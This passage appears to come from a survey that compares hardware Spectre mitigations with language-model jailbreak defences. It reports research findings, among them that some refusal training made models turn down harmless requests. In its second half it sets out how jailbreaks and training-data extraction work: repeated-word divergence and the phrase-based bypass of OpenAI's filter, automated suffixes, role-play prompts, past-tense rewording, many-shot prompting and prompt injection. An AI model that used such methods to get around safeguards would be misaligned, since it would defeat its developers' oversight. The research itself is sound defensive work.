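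It is also unclear whether one optimisation in the AMD version is safe. To keep the kernel small, this version restores the registers for jumps and calls in a single shared function, so that function's return runs with the registers full. The kernel cleans the predictor's entry for this return when it takes over from a program, and relies on a call shortly before the return to supply the right prediction. Safe RET relied on a similarly short interval, and Interrupt Injection poisoned the predictor within it. The team describes a test against Inception but none with a timed interrupt.

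That aside, the two techniques together defend against the whole class of attacks that misdirect an indirect branch and use what is in the registers, regardless of which predictor the attacker poisons or how. They don't cover variant 1, because the kernel doesn't empty its registers before an ordinary `if`, or Meltdown-type attacks, in which the attacker's own instruction reads the secret.

### InvisiSpec: keeping speculation out of the cache

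Several research groups have instead proposed processors that keep the secret from leaking, whatever caused the wrong speculation. An early design, InvisiSpec, aims to leave no trace of discarded loads in the data caches. *Correction*, the revised version of the InvisiSpec paper by Yan, Choi and colleagues, describes a separate buffer that receives the data from speculative loads, so the caches stay unchanged if the processor discards a load. Later instructions can use the buffered data immediately. Once a load is safe, the processor repeats it to update the caches and, where necessary, checks that the data hasn't changed.

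The defence has two versions, which differ in when they treat a load as safe. The narrower version waits until the processor has resolved all earlier branches, and slowed programs by 5 per cent in simulations. The broader version waits until nothing earlier can cause the processor to discard the load, and slowed them by 17 per cent. Protecting the same loads with barriers slowed programs by 82 and 231 per cent respectively.

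Yan and colleagues left other channels, such as the timing of arithmetic units, to future work. They noted that a system can block the arithmetic-unit channel by not running the attacker and the victim on the two threads of one core. An attacker usually has to observe competition for these units as it happens and from the same core, whereas a change in a shared cache persists and is visible from other cores.

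Behnia, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Speculative Interference Attacks*, showed how to turn the first kind of trace into the second. Their example uses Delay-on-Miss, a simpler design in which a speculative load may proceed only if its data is already in the first-level cache. Suppose that the secret is a single bit:

1. Before a mispredicted branch, the program has two ordinary loads, X and Y, which the processor has not yet carried out.
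2. Past the branch, a transient instruction reads the secret bit and uses it to choose between two addresses, one in the cache and one not.
3. If the chosen address is in the cache, the instructions that depend on it run at once. Otherwise, they wait.
4. When they run, they compete for the processor's resources with the older instructions that prepare load X. X is delayed, and Y reaches the cache first.
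5. The processor discards the transient instructions but keeps X and Y, which belong to the correct path. The cache's record of which line to replace next depends on the order in which they arrived, and the attacker can read the secret bit from that order.

InvisiSpec does not hide X or Y, because neither is speculative with respect to the branch. Behnia and colleagues demonstrated three forms of this interference on a real machine, all visible from another core. This is a bypass, because the secret leaks through the caches that InvisiSpec was supposed to protect. InvisiSpec would stop speculative loads from changing the cache directly, but it is only an instance fix for the class of attacks that leak through the cache.

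Randal reports that designs that undo cache changes after a misprediction have the same weakness. A later design, GhostMinion, was meant to fix the problem, but another team then found a variant that bypassed it.

### Speculative taint tracking

Speculative taint tracking lets the processor read a secret on the wrong path but stops it from leaking that secret. The processor marks data from a speculative load as tainted, along with anything computed from that data. Ordinary arithmetic on tainted values can continue, but an instruction that could reveal a tainted value, such as a load whose address depends on it, has to wait until the original load is no longer speculative.

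In the variant 1 example, the value of `array1[x]` is tainted, so the processor can't use it to choose a position in `array2` until the bounds check completes. If the check fails, the processor discards both loads, and the second one has never reached the cache.

Taint tracking covers more than the cache, provided its designers know every kind of instruction that can reveal a value. Randal cites later work that found omissions. Speculative stores could still leak data through the buffer of address translations and through the store buffer. The design also protected only data that the victim loaded speculatively, not secrets it had already loaded in the normal way. An extension called Speculative Privacy Tracking protects those too, with a performance overhead of up to 45 per cent. Taint tracking is thus a class fix for speculatively loaded data, but only when the data leaks through a channel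 the designers have listed.

The inventors reported a slowdown of 14.5 per cent. Another team later measured slowdowns of up to 44.5 per cent when protecting data in memory and 63.4 per cent when registers were included. Other designs show a similar pattern. *Efficient invisible speculative execution through selective delay and value prediction*, which proposes a competitor to InvisiSpec, reports a 46 per cent slowdown for InvisiSpec. SpecTerminator's slowdown was 6 per cent in its own paper and 25 per cent in an independent evaluation. Differences in simulators and test programs may explain part of the gap, but a manufacturer deciding whether to build such a design has reason to doubt the lowest figure.

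### ConTExT: marking the secrets

*ConTExT* (Schwarz, Lipp and colleagues, 2019) reduces the performance overhead by protecting only data that a developer has marked as secret. The compiler groups these variables, and the operating system sets a spare bit in the page-table entries for their memory. When a transient instruction tries to read marked data, the processor supplies a dummy value, such as zero. Each register has a similar bit, so the protection extends to values computed from a secret.

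Of the three hardware approaches, this one covers the widest range of attacks. It works whatever predictor, gadget or channel an attack uses. It also stops microarchitectural data sampling, because a marked value can't be used transiently whichever buffer it came from. Using an emulator, Schwarz and colleagues estimated an overhead below 1 per cent for most real programs. On existing processors, they approximated the design by keeping secrets in memory that the processor may not cache. This gave an upper estimate of 71.14 per cent overhead for security-critical programs, but secrets could still leak from the processor's buffers.

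ConTExT defends against the whole class, but only for data that someone has marked as secret. Listing a program's secrets is much easier than finding every piece of code that might leak them, as fixing variant 1 requires, and may even be simple for a program that handles a few encryption keys. But a browser or a kernel holds other people's messages, passwords and documents, and its developers can't always tell which of them matter. They could mark all of a user's memory, but the ConTExT paper warns that this can slow programs severely. The design also doesn't help if the program reveals a secret in normal execution, for instance by branching on it.

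### New predictors and new processors

While researchers worked on these designs, manufacturers were adding new kinds of speculation. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Ruhr University Bochum disclosed two attacks on Apple's processors, SLAP and FLOP. According to Kim, Genkin and Yarom in *SLAP*, most attacks since 2018 had made a processor follow the wrong path through a program, while SLAP and FLOP make it use the wrong data.

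SLAP exploits a predictor that guesses which address a program will read next, based on its earlier reads. According to The Hacker News' *SLAP & FLOP Attacks* (2025), Apple has used this predictor since the M2 and A15 chips. If the guess is wrong, the processor can transiently compute with data the program should not have reached. The researchers showed an attacker could recover email content and browsing behaviour from Safari.

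FLOP affects the newer M3, M4 and A17 chips, which guess the value a memory read will return. A wrong guess can make a program skip the checks that protect its memory, according to *Security Vulnerabilities Discovered in Apple Processors* from CASA, the Bochum research centre where part of the team works. Semiconductor Engineering's *Apple CPU Attacks SLAP and FLOP* quotes the researchers as saying they read arbitrary memory in Safari and Chrome this way, and recovered location history, calendar events and credit card information.

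Neither attack starts with a mispredicted branch, so cleaning or isolating the branch predictor would not remove the cause. The broader version of InvisiSpec would in principle hide the direct cache traces, because it treats every load that the processor might discard as unsafe. That version was designed to cover sources of speculation that nobody had exploited yet.

Defences can also introduce new predictors. The competitor to InvisiSpec delays loads that miss the first-level cache and guesses their values to save time, on the grounds that nobody outside the core can see the guess. *Evolution of Defenses against Transient-Execution Attacks* (Canella, Pudukotai Dinakarrao and colleagues, 2020) warned about another proposal that a false predicted value could divert a victim just as a false branch prediction does. The later FLOP attack doesn't target either defence, but it confirms that value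 prediction can be dangerous.

The problem also affects RISC-V, an open instruction set for which any company may design processors. *ProcReverser* (2026) cites work by Gerlach and colleagues on commercial RISC-V chips that execute instructions out of order. They found that the conditions for a Spectre attack and the effectiveness of mitigations depend on how the chip is implemented. A fix that works on one company's chip may therefore fail on another's, even though both run the same programs.

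### The case for fixing one attack at a time

InvisiSpec, taint tracking and ConTExT all require new processors. Cauligi, Disselkoen and colleagues (2021) point out in *SoK* that hardware takes a long time to design and to replace. An operator of a million existing servers can install a kernel patch this week, and even a patch that stops only the published exploit blocks the one attack that anybody can copy.

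General software defences are available now, but they slow down code that no attacker can reach. Randal cites a slowdown of up to 440 per cent when a program uses LFENCE barriers everywhere. Speculative load hardening, a compiler technique that masks loads on mispredicted paths, slows programs less. Cauligi and colleagues considered it safe against variant 1 but needlessly slow, because it protects every array access and most don't need it. Its first version slowed programs by 36 per cent. Researchers then found leaks in it, and the versions that closed them slowed programs by 127 and 165 per cent. Operators who run only trusted programs on a machine would gain very little from accepting such slowdowns.

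The threat may also be smaller than one would guess from the number of papers, since there is little public evidence of real-world attacks. Intel knew of no complete TONTOU attack in practice, and Schwarzl and Pedersen found no sign of anyone else using their method against Cloudflare. Most of the published exploits require the attacker to already be running code on the victim's machine, and such an attacker may find an ordinary software bug easier to use.

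This last argument is the weakest of the three. Each of those two statements covers only one attack. An attacker who only reads memory doesn't have to change any files, and monitoring can miss the attack. Most proposed detectors watch the processor's performance counters for unusual cache activity, and Canella and colleagues cite several studies that found these detectors trivial to evade. The lack of known victims is some evidence that these attacks are rare, but it doesn't rule them out.

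### Randal's reply

Randal objects that the popular mitigations slow programs while leaving users exposed to most variants. Each slowdown looks acceptable compared with doing nothing, but users bear all of them together. The slowdowns can also grow. The hardware setting against variant 4 slowed programs by 8 per cent in 2018 and by 34 per cent in a 2022 measurement, possibly because newer chips implement it more completely. If manufacturers continue this way, she expects many generations of processors to get slower with each new layer of fixes and remain vulnerable.

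The measurements on Zen 4 support her. A defence against a whole class had less overhead there than the series of fixes it replaced, including on server programs, and it needed no new hardware. But these measurements come from one prototype on one processor, and the Intel results show that a general defence can also add to the total overhead.

She also questions the common belief that switching off speculation would be far too slow. Many papers dismiss the idea without measuring the slowdown, and the few that measured it found it comparable to that of other mitigations. In her view, switching off speculation is still the only approach that eliminates every variant of Spectre.

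Her criticism is less persuasive as an explanation of why manufacturers have not adopted something better. She considers selective speculation, the group of designs that includes taint tracking, the most successful approach so far, but concedes that none of them yet gives strong guarantees. Canella and colleagues surveyed the field in 2020 and found no industry defence that stops transient instructions from encoding a secret. For hiding or undoing the traces, they listed only academic proposals. A company that had built InvisiSpec into a processor in 2019 would have learned about speculative interference the following year, after it had sold the chips.

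As a compromise, Randal suggests switching off speculation only within a chosen security domain, such as a virtual machine, an enclave or a small region of code. This would protect the code inside from attacks and also keep it from attacking anything else. As with ConTExT, the slowdown would mainly affect the code that needs protection. She offers this as a possibility for future processors, but gives no design or measurement of the slowdown.

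## Jailbreaks: blocking a published attack while the weakness remains

An engineer can locate a hardware mitigation by finding a barrier in a program's machine code or looking up a setting in a processor's manual, even if the manufacturer keeps the details secret. A language model's refusals come from its training, and no line of code or written rule produces them. This makes it harder to tell whether a patch has removed a weakness or only blocked the published attack.

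### How a model learns to refuse

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Instruction tuning then teaches it to do what a user asks, often in conversation. Finally, in alignment, developers adjust the model towards answers that people rate highly under guidelines that call for refusing harmful or inappropriate requests.

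All three stages adjust the same large set of numbers, the model's weights. The last stage makes refusals more likely for the kinds of request it covers. It does not reliably erase what the model learned earlier or add a separate check that every request must pass. Developers have to try requests to find out which ones a model will refuse.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. For example, a harmless-looking instruction about the style of the answer can make the model unlikely to continue with a refusal.

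The researchers tested this by changing the instruction while keeping the harmful request the same. GPT-4 answered 22 per cent of the harmful requests when told to open its answer agreeably, compared with 6 per cent when told to open with a neutral greeting. They also traced the conflict to the training method published for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 is based. That method penalises a model during safety training if it drifts too far from its pretrained version or gets worse at predicting ordinary text. A larger model trained the same way would have the same conflict.

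The second cause, mismatched generalisation, arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training. A model may be able to interpret a request in an unusual form that safety training didn't cover, and answer it. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to interpret requests written in a common computer encoding, while GPT-4 could interpret them and answered about a third of the harmful ones. The more capable model thus had a weakness that its predecessor lacked, much as Apple's newer chips became vulnerable to FLOP when they began predicting values.

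Wei and colleagues tried their attacks on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. Their strongest combination of techniques got GPT-4 to answer 94 per cent of them and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 to answer 81 per cent. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. They counted any answer that was on topic and did not grade its accuracy, so the figures measure failures to refuse and not the harm an attacker could do.

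The evidence for the two causes is indirect, because the researchers could only send prompts to these models and read the replies. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls them a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for such failures are not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims to confirm mismatched generalisation by combining attack techniques that a model can resist individually.

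Although the two causes are hypotheses, researchers can use them to define the flaw class before looking at the next attack. For instance, training a model to refuse requests in one encoding fixes only a single attack if the model can read other encodings. Wei and colleagues argue that fixing the whole class may require safety mechanisms as capable as the model itself.

### The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT

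In July 2023 a researcher at Google DeepMind noticed that ChatGPT behaved oddly when a prompt repeated a word many times. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues turned this into an attack on gpt-3.5-turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). When asked to repeat a single word forever, the model repeated it several hundred times and then began producing unrelated text, a shift the researchers call divergence. Much of this text was nonsense, but a small part was copied exactly from the model's training data.

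OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers merged four public collections of text into a nine-terabyte substitute. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens (about 38 words) appeared word for word in the substitute. This test misses any training data that the public collections lack.

The researchers extracted more than 10,000 different passages with $200 worth of queries. The 2025 version of the paper raises that figure to 27,171. The longest passage was over 4,000 characters. The passages included complete poems, program code and personal information about dozens of people.

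When gpt-3.5-turbo was given ordinary prompts, only 0.02 per cent of the tokens it produced belonged to copied passages, compared with at least 0.85 per cent for a related OpenAI model without the chatbot training. The attack raised the rate about 150-fold, so the training had mostly hidden the memorised text. OpenAI had said that it trained GPT-4 not to reproduce training data, and it probably trained gpt-3.5-turbo similarly. The attack is a jailbreak in the sense that it bypasses such training, although the user never asks for anything forbidden.

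### A filter and the gap in it

The researchers told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August 2023 and published it on 28 November. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), by security engineers at Dropbox, reports that OpenAI had by then begun to reject prompts that repeated a single token many times. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service* reports that ChatGPT also began to flag requests to repeat a word forever as a breach of its rules.

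The protection did not reach every copy of the model at once. In The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, a reporter describes retrying the attack after the fix. GPT-4 blocked it, and GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's service kept repeating the word without switching to other text. GPT-3.5 on Microsoft Azure still broke into random text, though the reporter could not confirm that any of it came from the training data.

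In January 2024 Breitenbach and Wood found that the filter did not block repeated phrases longer than one token. They used such a phrase to get GPT-3.5 to reproduce more than 100 tokens from a software tool's manual. They also got GPT-4, which the original paper had not attacked, to produce a long passage from Genesis. The second result is weaker evidence of a leak, since the match was not exact, the passage did not appear every time, and the Bible is a public text. Dropbox reported the findings on 24 January, and by 29 January OpenAI's filter covered the longer phrases too.

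The filter matched only the published example, as Microsoft's compiler did in Kocher's test, so Breitenbach and Wood sidestepped it with a small change to the input. Their attack also drew on work older than the patch. Dropbox had known since April 2023 that repeated sequences could make OpenAI's models ignore their instructions.

### Exploits and vulnerabilities

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the blog post published with the original attack, had warned of this. It distinguishes a vulnerability, a flaw in a system, from an exploit, an attack that uses the flaw. Its example is a website that builds database commands by pasting in whatever a user types. An attacker can type a command that deletes a table. A firewall that drops any request containing that command stops this exploit, but the website still treats users' text as commands, and an attacker can find another way to do the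 same damage.

The researchers name two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT: it memorises training data, and it can be made to diverge. A filter for repeated words fixes neither. In the terms used for processors, patching an exploit is an instance fix, and fixing the vulnerability is a class fix.

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) makes a broader comparison with the history of cybersecurity. It calls jailbreak patches "bandaids" that target one attack mechanism while many similar ones may remain, and argues for designing models to be secure from the start.

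Programmers can fix the database flaw for good by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Separating the two would not stop a chatbot's user from asking for something harmful, because the user is supposed to give the chatbot instructions.

### Extraction without repetition

The 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues includes a second attack, which they developed in late 2023 and early 2024. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its models, which means training them further on the customers' own examples. The researchers used 1,000 examples, at a cost of $3, to teach gpt-3.5-turbo to continue a piece of text instead of replying as a chatbot. In the best version, 16.9 per cent of the tokens the model then produced belonged to passages copied from its training data. The same approach worked on GPT-4, where the figure was 11.4 per cent.

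The prompts in this attack contain no repetition, so even a perfect repetition filter would not have affected it. The researchers expect it to be harder to patch than the repeated-word attack unless companies significantly change how fine-tuning works.

Divergence itself remained unexplained until Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced it in models whose weights are public, mainly Llama 2. As a model processes a token, it gives more weight to some earlier tokens than to others, which is called attention. Models learn to pay a great deal of attention to the very first token, and this seems to help them write fluently. The failure happens in four steps:

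1. The model's first attention layer marks the token at the start of the text.
2. A neuron in a later layer responds to the mark by making that token's internal values very large, which draws attention to it.
3. When one token repeats many times, the first layer cannot tell the repetitions from a token at the start, and marks them too.
4. The repeated tokens then draw far too much attention, and the output departs from the instruction.

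The team proved a version of the third step. When a fixed piece of text is followed by *n* repetitions of a token, the model's internal representation of the last repetition approaches that of the token alone as *n* grows. In Llama 2, they saw this effect within 500 repetitions.

The researchers used their knowledge of the mechanism to construct inputs that trigger it without repeating any token, which even a thorough filter for repetition would miss. They also designed a correction to the mechanism itself, and report that it works against both kinds of input without making the model worse at other tasks. If that holds up, it fixes the whole class of attacks that cause divergence through this mechanism. Researchers can rarely identify the part of a model responsible for a weakness, and they could here because the model's weights were public. Outsiders cannot check whether ChatGPT diverged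 for the same reason, because its weights are not public.

Such a correction would leave the memorised text in the model. Results on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro suggest that the two vulnerabilities, divergence and memorisation, are fairly independent. The model diverged in 44 per cent of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35 per cent of the tokens it then produced were copied training data, from 23 documents. Fine-tuning extracted a great deal of text without any divergence.

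### Memorised books in 2025

Later tests of divergence gave mixed results. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash could still be made to diverge, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini kept repeating as instructed. The researchers did not try to extract training data.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) looked for memorised text directly. In August and September 2025, they gave four commercial models the opening of a book and asked for the rest. If a model refused, they used a jailbreak that automatically and randomly changes the wording and spelling of the instruction until one version works. If the model continued the opening correctly, they kept asking for more. The table shows their best single run on each model with the first *Harry Potter* novel.

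| Model | Share of the book recovered nearly word for word | Altered instructions tried |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 per cent | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 per cent | None needed |
| Grok 3 | 70.3 per cent | None needed |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 per cent | 5,179 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the models by safety. The novel was also an unusually good target. Most experiments on the eleven in-copyright books they tried recovered 10 per cent or less. But two years after OpenAI filtered repeated words, other methods could still extract large amounts of memorised text, and two of the models required no jailbreak.

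The team notified the four companies on 9 September 2025. Ninety days later, the method still worked on some of the systems. The companies have since released newer models, which this experiment did not cover.

### Automatically generated attacks

A person had to think of the repeated-word attack. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes an automated search for a suffix, a string of characters that makes a model more likely to comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. The suffix may look like gibberish. "Universal" means that one suffix works with many different requests, and "transferable" means that a suffix found on one model can also work on others. An attacker can therefore run the search on a model with public weights and then try the result on a commercial one.

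A company that blocks a published suffix stops only that suffix, and it is hard to think of a narrower instance fix. Whatever made the model respond to the suffix is still there, so the attacker can run the search program again to look for another. VUSec's InSpectre Gadget put kernel developers in a similar position, because removing published gadgets gives little protection once a program can find more.

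The jailbreak that Ahmed and colleagues used is also automatic, but much simpler. It needs no access to a model's weights and relies on refusals being only probable. As with the random histories in branch history injection, enough attempts make a success likely. If the attempts are independent, a model that refuses 99 per cent of the time has about a 63 per cent chance of answering at least once in 100 attempts. Training that halves the chance of an answer on each attempt roughly doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs. This helps if each attempt costs money or risks detection, and GPT-4.1 did take about 20 times longer to jailbreak than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But such training doesn't remove the weakness, because the model still sometimes answers.

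Ahmed and colleagues chose this method because it was simple, and it worked so easily that they did not try anything more sophisticated. Automatic search could therefore still defeat some commercial models' refusals in 2025. This does not show that the suffixes of 2023 still work, because the two methods differ.

### "Do Anything Now" and other role-play prompts

The best-known family of jailbreaks needs no computation. A "Do Anything Now" prompt, or DAN, asks the model to play a character who ignores the usual restrictions. Users shared these prompts online, and *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreaks collected "in the wild", is named after them. Wei and colleagues attribute the prompts' success to competing objectives. The prompt gives many detailed instructions about the character and how its answers should begin, and a model trained to follow instructions tends to follow these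 despite the restrictions.

They tested popular role-play prompts of this kind, taken in April 2023 from a website where users voted for the best ones. The table compares two of these prompts with the encoding attack. Each figure is the share of the 32 harmful requests that the model answered.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First role-play prompt | 97 per cent | 75 per cent | 0 |
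| Second role-play prompt | 78 per cent | 53 per cent | 0 |
| Encoded request | 3 per cent | 34 per cent | 38 per cent |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |

Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. The training evidently stopped nearly all role-play attacks from working, but it left the model open to other forms of request. Attacks that combined several techniques used these other forms.

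Claude v1.3 refused even a harmless control request when it appeared inside these role-play prompts. This suggests that the model had learned to respond to the form of the prompt more than to what the user wanted. As a result, the fix blocked harmless role play while still letting through harmful requests in another form.

GPT-4's refusals also depended on how an attack was presented. It refused every harmful request when the researchers put another popular role-play prompt in the user's message. When they put the same prompt in the system prompt, a separate field for developers' general instructions to the model, GPT-4 answered 53 per cent of the requests.

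These figures describe models from early 2023. According to a December 2025 article in Quanta Magazine, the simplest jailbreaks, which just told a model to ignore its safety instructions, date from the early years of chatbots. The article's recent example was a harmful request rewritten as a poem. It says companies patch such jailbreaks quickly because they can do so without retraining the whole model. OpenAI took five days to widen its filter after Dropbox's report, whereas Intel asked Moghimi to keep Downfall secret for a year. Faster patches are better for exposed users, but a company that can block each new attack within days has less reason to look for the cause.

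### When the jailbreak is an ordinary request

Filters and targeted training both need something that distinguishes an attack from normal use. A dispute in June 2026 concerned a case where there may be no such difference. The US government had sent Anthropic a directive over a reported jailbreak of its Claude Fable 5 model. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces on his weblog, Anthropic called the attack a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

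Anthropic said that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, and by its own account the government had given it only verbal evidence. But if the description is right, a programmer trying to secure the code would make the same request as an attacker trying to break into it, and the prompt contains no odd string or character to block. Willison quotes an assessment that Anthropic could not remove the capability without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches.

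## Jailbreaks: whether training and filters generalise to new attacks

OpenAI's filter for repeated words missed repeated phrases because it matched only the published example. Developers can do better by training a model, or a separate filter, on many attacks in the hope that it learns what they have in common. Such training usually generalises to some extent, so a model that has learned to refuse several thousand harmful requests will also refuse many it has never seen. It is less clear whether the model can withstand people who search for the requests it still answers.

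A defence that doesn't stop every attack can also be useful if it makes the next successful one harder to find. Cryptography often relies on difficulty alone, since anyone can try every possible key but no computer could finish in time. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) accept this kind of security, but say a defence doesn't provide it if an attacker can succeed with a day's work on a cluster of graphics processors. When a defence leaves the underlying flaw in place, its value depends on how much harder it makes attacks.

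### Questions about the past

In 2024 leading models refused almost every harmful request stated plainly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that many would answer if an attacker rephrased the request as a question about the past. They took 100 harmful requests and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rephrase each up to 20 times. They counted an attack as successful if another language model classified at least one reply as harmful.

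With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1 per cent for direct requests to 88 per cent with the attack, and against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0 to 53 per cent. One attempt was enough for 57 per cent of the requests to GPT-4o. With a stricter judge, based on Llama 3, the GPT-4o success rate was 65 per cent instead of 88.

The researchers also tried an older attack, the automatically generated suffixes described earlier. The table gives success rates according to the stricter judge.

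| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Generated suffixes | 47 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Past-tense rewording | 47 per cent | 65 per cent |

The newer model, GPT-4o, resisted the known suffix attack almost completely but was more vulnerable to the new one, past-tense rewording. OpenAI's defences may not fully explain the resistance to suffixes, because the suffixes came from a search on a different model, Vicuna, and may transfer less well to GPT-4o. A model called R2D2 gives clearer evidence because its developers trained it specifically against generated suffixes. Past-tense rewording succeeded on 98 per cent of requests to R2D2, up from 23 per cent for direct requests.

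Rewording requests in the future tense worked less well than in the past tense, with 61 per cent success on GPT-4o and 5 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that harmful requests about future or hypothetical events may be more common in safety training data, or that models treat questions about the past as harmless history. They didn't test either explanation. The first would be a simple case of mismatched generalisation.

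They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests, using 394 rewordings of 50 of the harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. They tested the trained model on the other 50. To keep it from refusing everything, they added ordinary conversations to the training data in different proportions.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attacks that succeeded | Borderline but harmless requests refused |
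|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 24 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 0 | 22 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 2 per cent | 32 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 0 | 61 per cent |

The model had not seen the 50 test requests before, so the training did generalise: the model learned to refuse a form of attack, not just a list of prompts. But someone had to discover the past-tense attack first, and the version of the model that completely stopped it also refused seven times as many harmless requests as the original. The researchers expect more data to improve this trade-off. By the definition used for processors, the training is an instance fix, because it addresses one gap in the model's refusals and gives no reason to expect that others have closed.

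OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, had the same weakness. The attack succeeded on 78 per cent of requests to o1-preview, although the answers were often less specific. OpenAI had also put a filter in front of these models, but it too was weaker against reworded requests. On average, it blocked 78 per cent of direct requests but only 27 per cent of reworded ones.

### The many-shot power law

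Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given ten English sentences with French translations, a model will translate the eleventh. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used this ability against safety training by filling a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. Such prompts had only recently become possible, as the longest text a model could take in grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023.

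The team found that the attack's success follows a simple formula:

−log *P* = *C n*<sup>−α</sup> + *K*

Here *P* is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, and *n* is the number of examples in the prompt. The closer the left side (strictly, an average over many questions) is to zero, the more likely the answer. *C* sets the starting level, α sets how quickly the model learns from the examples, and *K* is a floor that the curve approaches as *n* grows. If *K* is zero, plotting the left side against *n* on logarithmic scales gives a straight line, with *C* setting its height and α its slope.

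Take invented values of *C* = 8, α = 0.5 and *K* = 0, and suppose the attacker wants −log *P* to reach 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37 per cent. Solving the formula for *n* gives

*n* = *C*<sup>1/α</sup> = 8<sup>2</sup> = 64 examples.

Now compare two kinds of training, one that doubles *C* and one that halves α.

| | *C* | α | Probability with one example | Examples needed for 37 per cent |
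|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 0.5 | 1 in 3,000 | 64 |
| Curve shifted | 16 | 0.5 | 1 in 9 million | 256 |
| Slope halved | 8 | 0.25 | 1 in 3,000 | 4,096 |

With the shifted curve, a developer who tested only short prompts would see a large improvement, because harmful answers become about 3,000 times rarer, but an attacker with a long prompt needs only four times as many examples. Halving the slope does not make harmful answers to short prompts any rarer, but the attacker then needs 64 times as many examples. If training reduced α to zero, adding examples would not help the attacker. Raising *K* above 1 would also put the 37 per cent target out of reach, however many examples the attacker used.

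In the team's experiments, ordinary safety training shifted the curve but left the slope largely unchanged, so the attack needed more examples but could still succeed. Training specifically against the attack, on prompts with up to ten examples, had the same result. Larger models had steeper slopes, so attacks on them needed fewer examples. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that a shift may be enough to protect a model that accepts only short prompts. But an attacker can combine the examples with another jailbreak, which moves the curve partway back down and reduces the number of examples needed.

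A warning placed before and after the user's text worked better, cutting the success rate of one 205-example attack from 61 to 2 per cent. The team left open how much such a warning would harm ordinary use.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) disputes the claim that training can't change the slope, and reports that fine-tuning flattened it and often eliminated it. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* had acknowledged that a different kind of training might work better. Cleaning the input before the model reads it also helped, and the two methods worked best together. On one set of harmful requests, the remaining slope implied that an attack would need about 256 examples to start working. Those would take up about 32,000 tokens, roughly four times that model's limit.

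This is good evidence that training can sometimes address the cause of an attack, because earlier training had failed to change the slope. The fix would cover many-shot attacks of any length in cases where the slope disappeared, but where some slope remained, the protection depended on the model's short context limit. A model with the same slope that accepts millions of tokens would give an attacker room for much longer prompts.

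### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Researchers often test a new defence against a fixed collection of known jailbreaks, or with a general attack program that isn't tailored to the defence. This is like testing a Spectre patch by running the published exploit. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that only adaptive attacks give a meaningful result. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and keeps changing the attack until it succeeds.

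Researchers retested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success rates. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Their automated methods all propose attacks, score the results, and use the best ones to produce the next round. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

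Only two of the 12 defences target jailbreaks. The others mainly target prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. The table shows 10 of the 12.

| Defence | Approach | Target | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds protective text to the prompt | Jailbreaks | 96 to 98 per cent |
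| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known attacks | Jailbreaks | 100 per cent |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat the trusted instructions | Prompt injection | Above 95 per cent |
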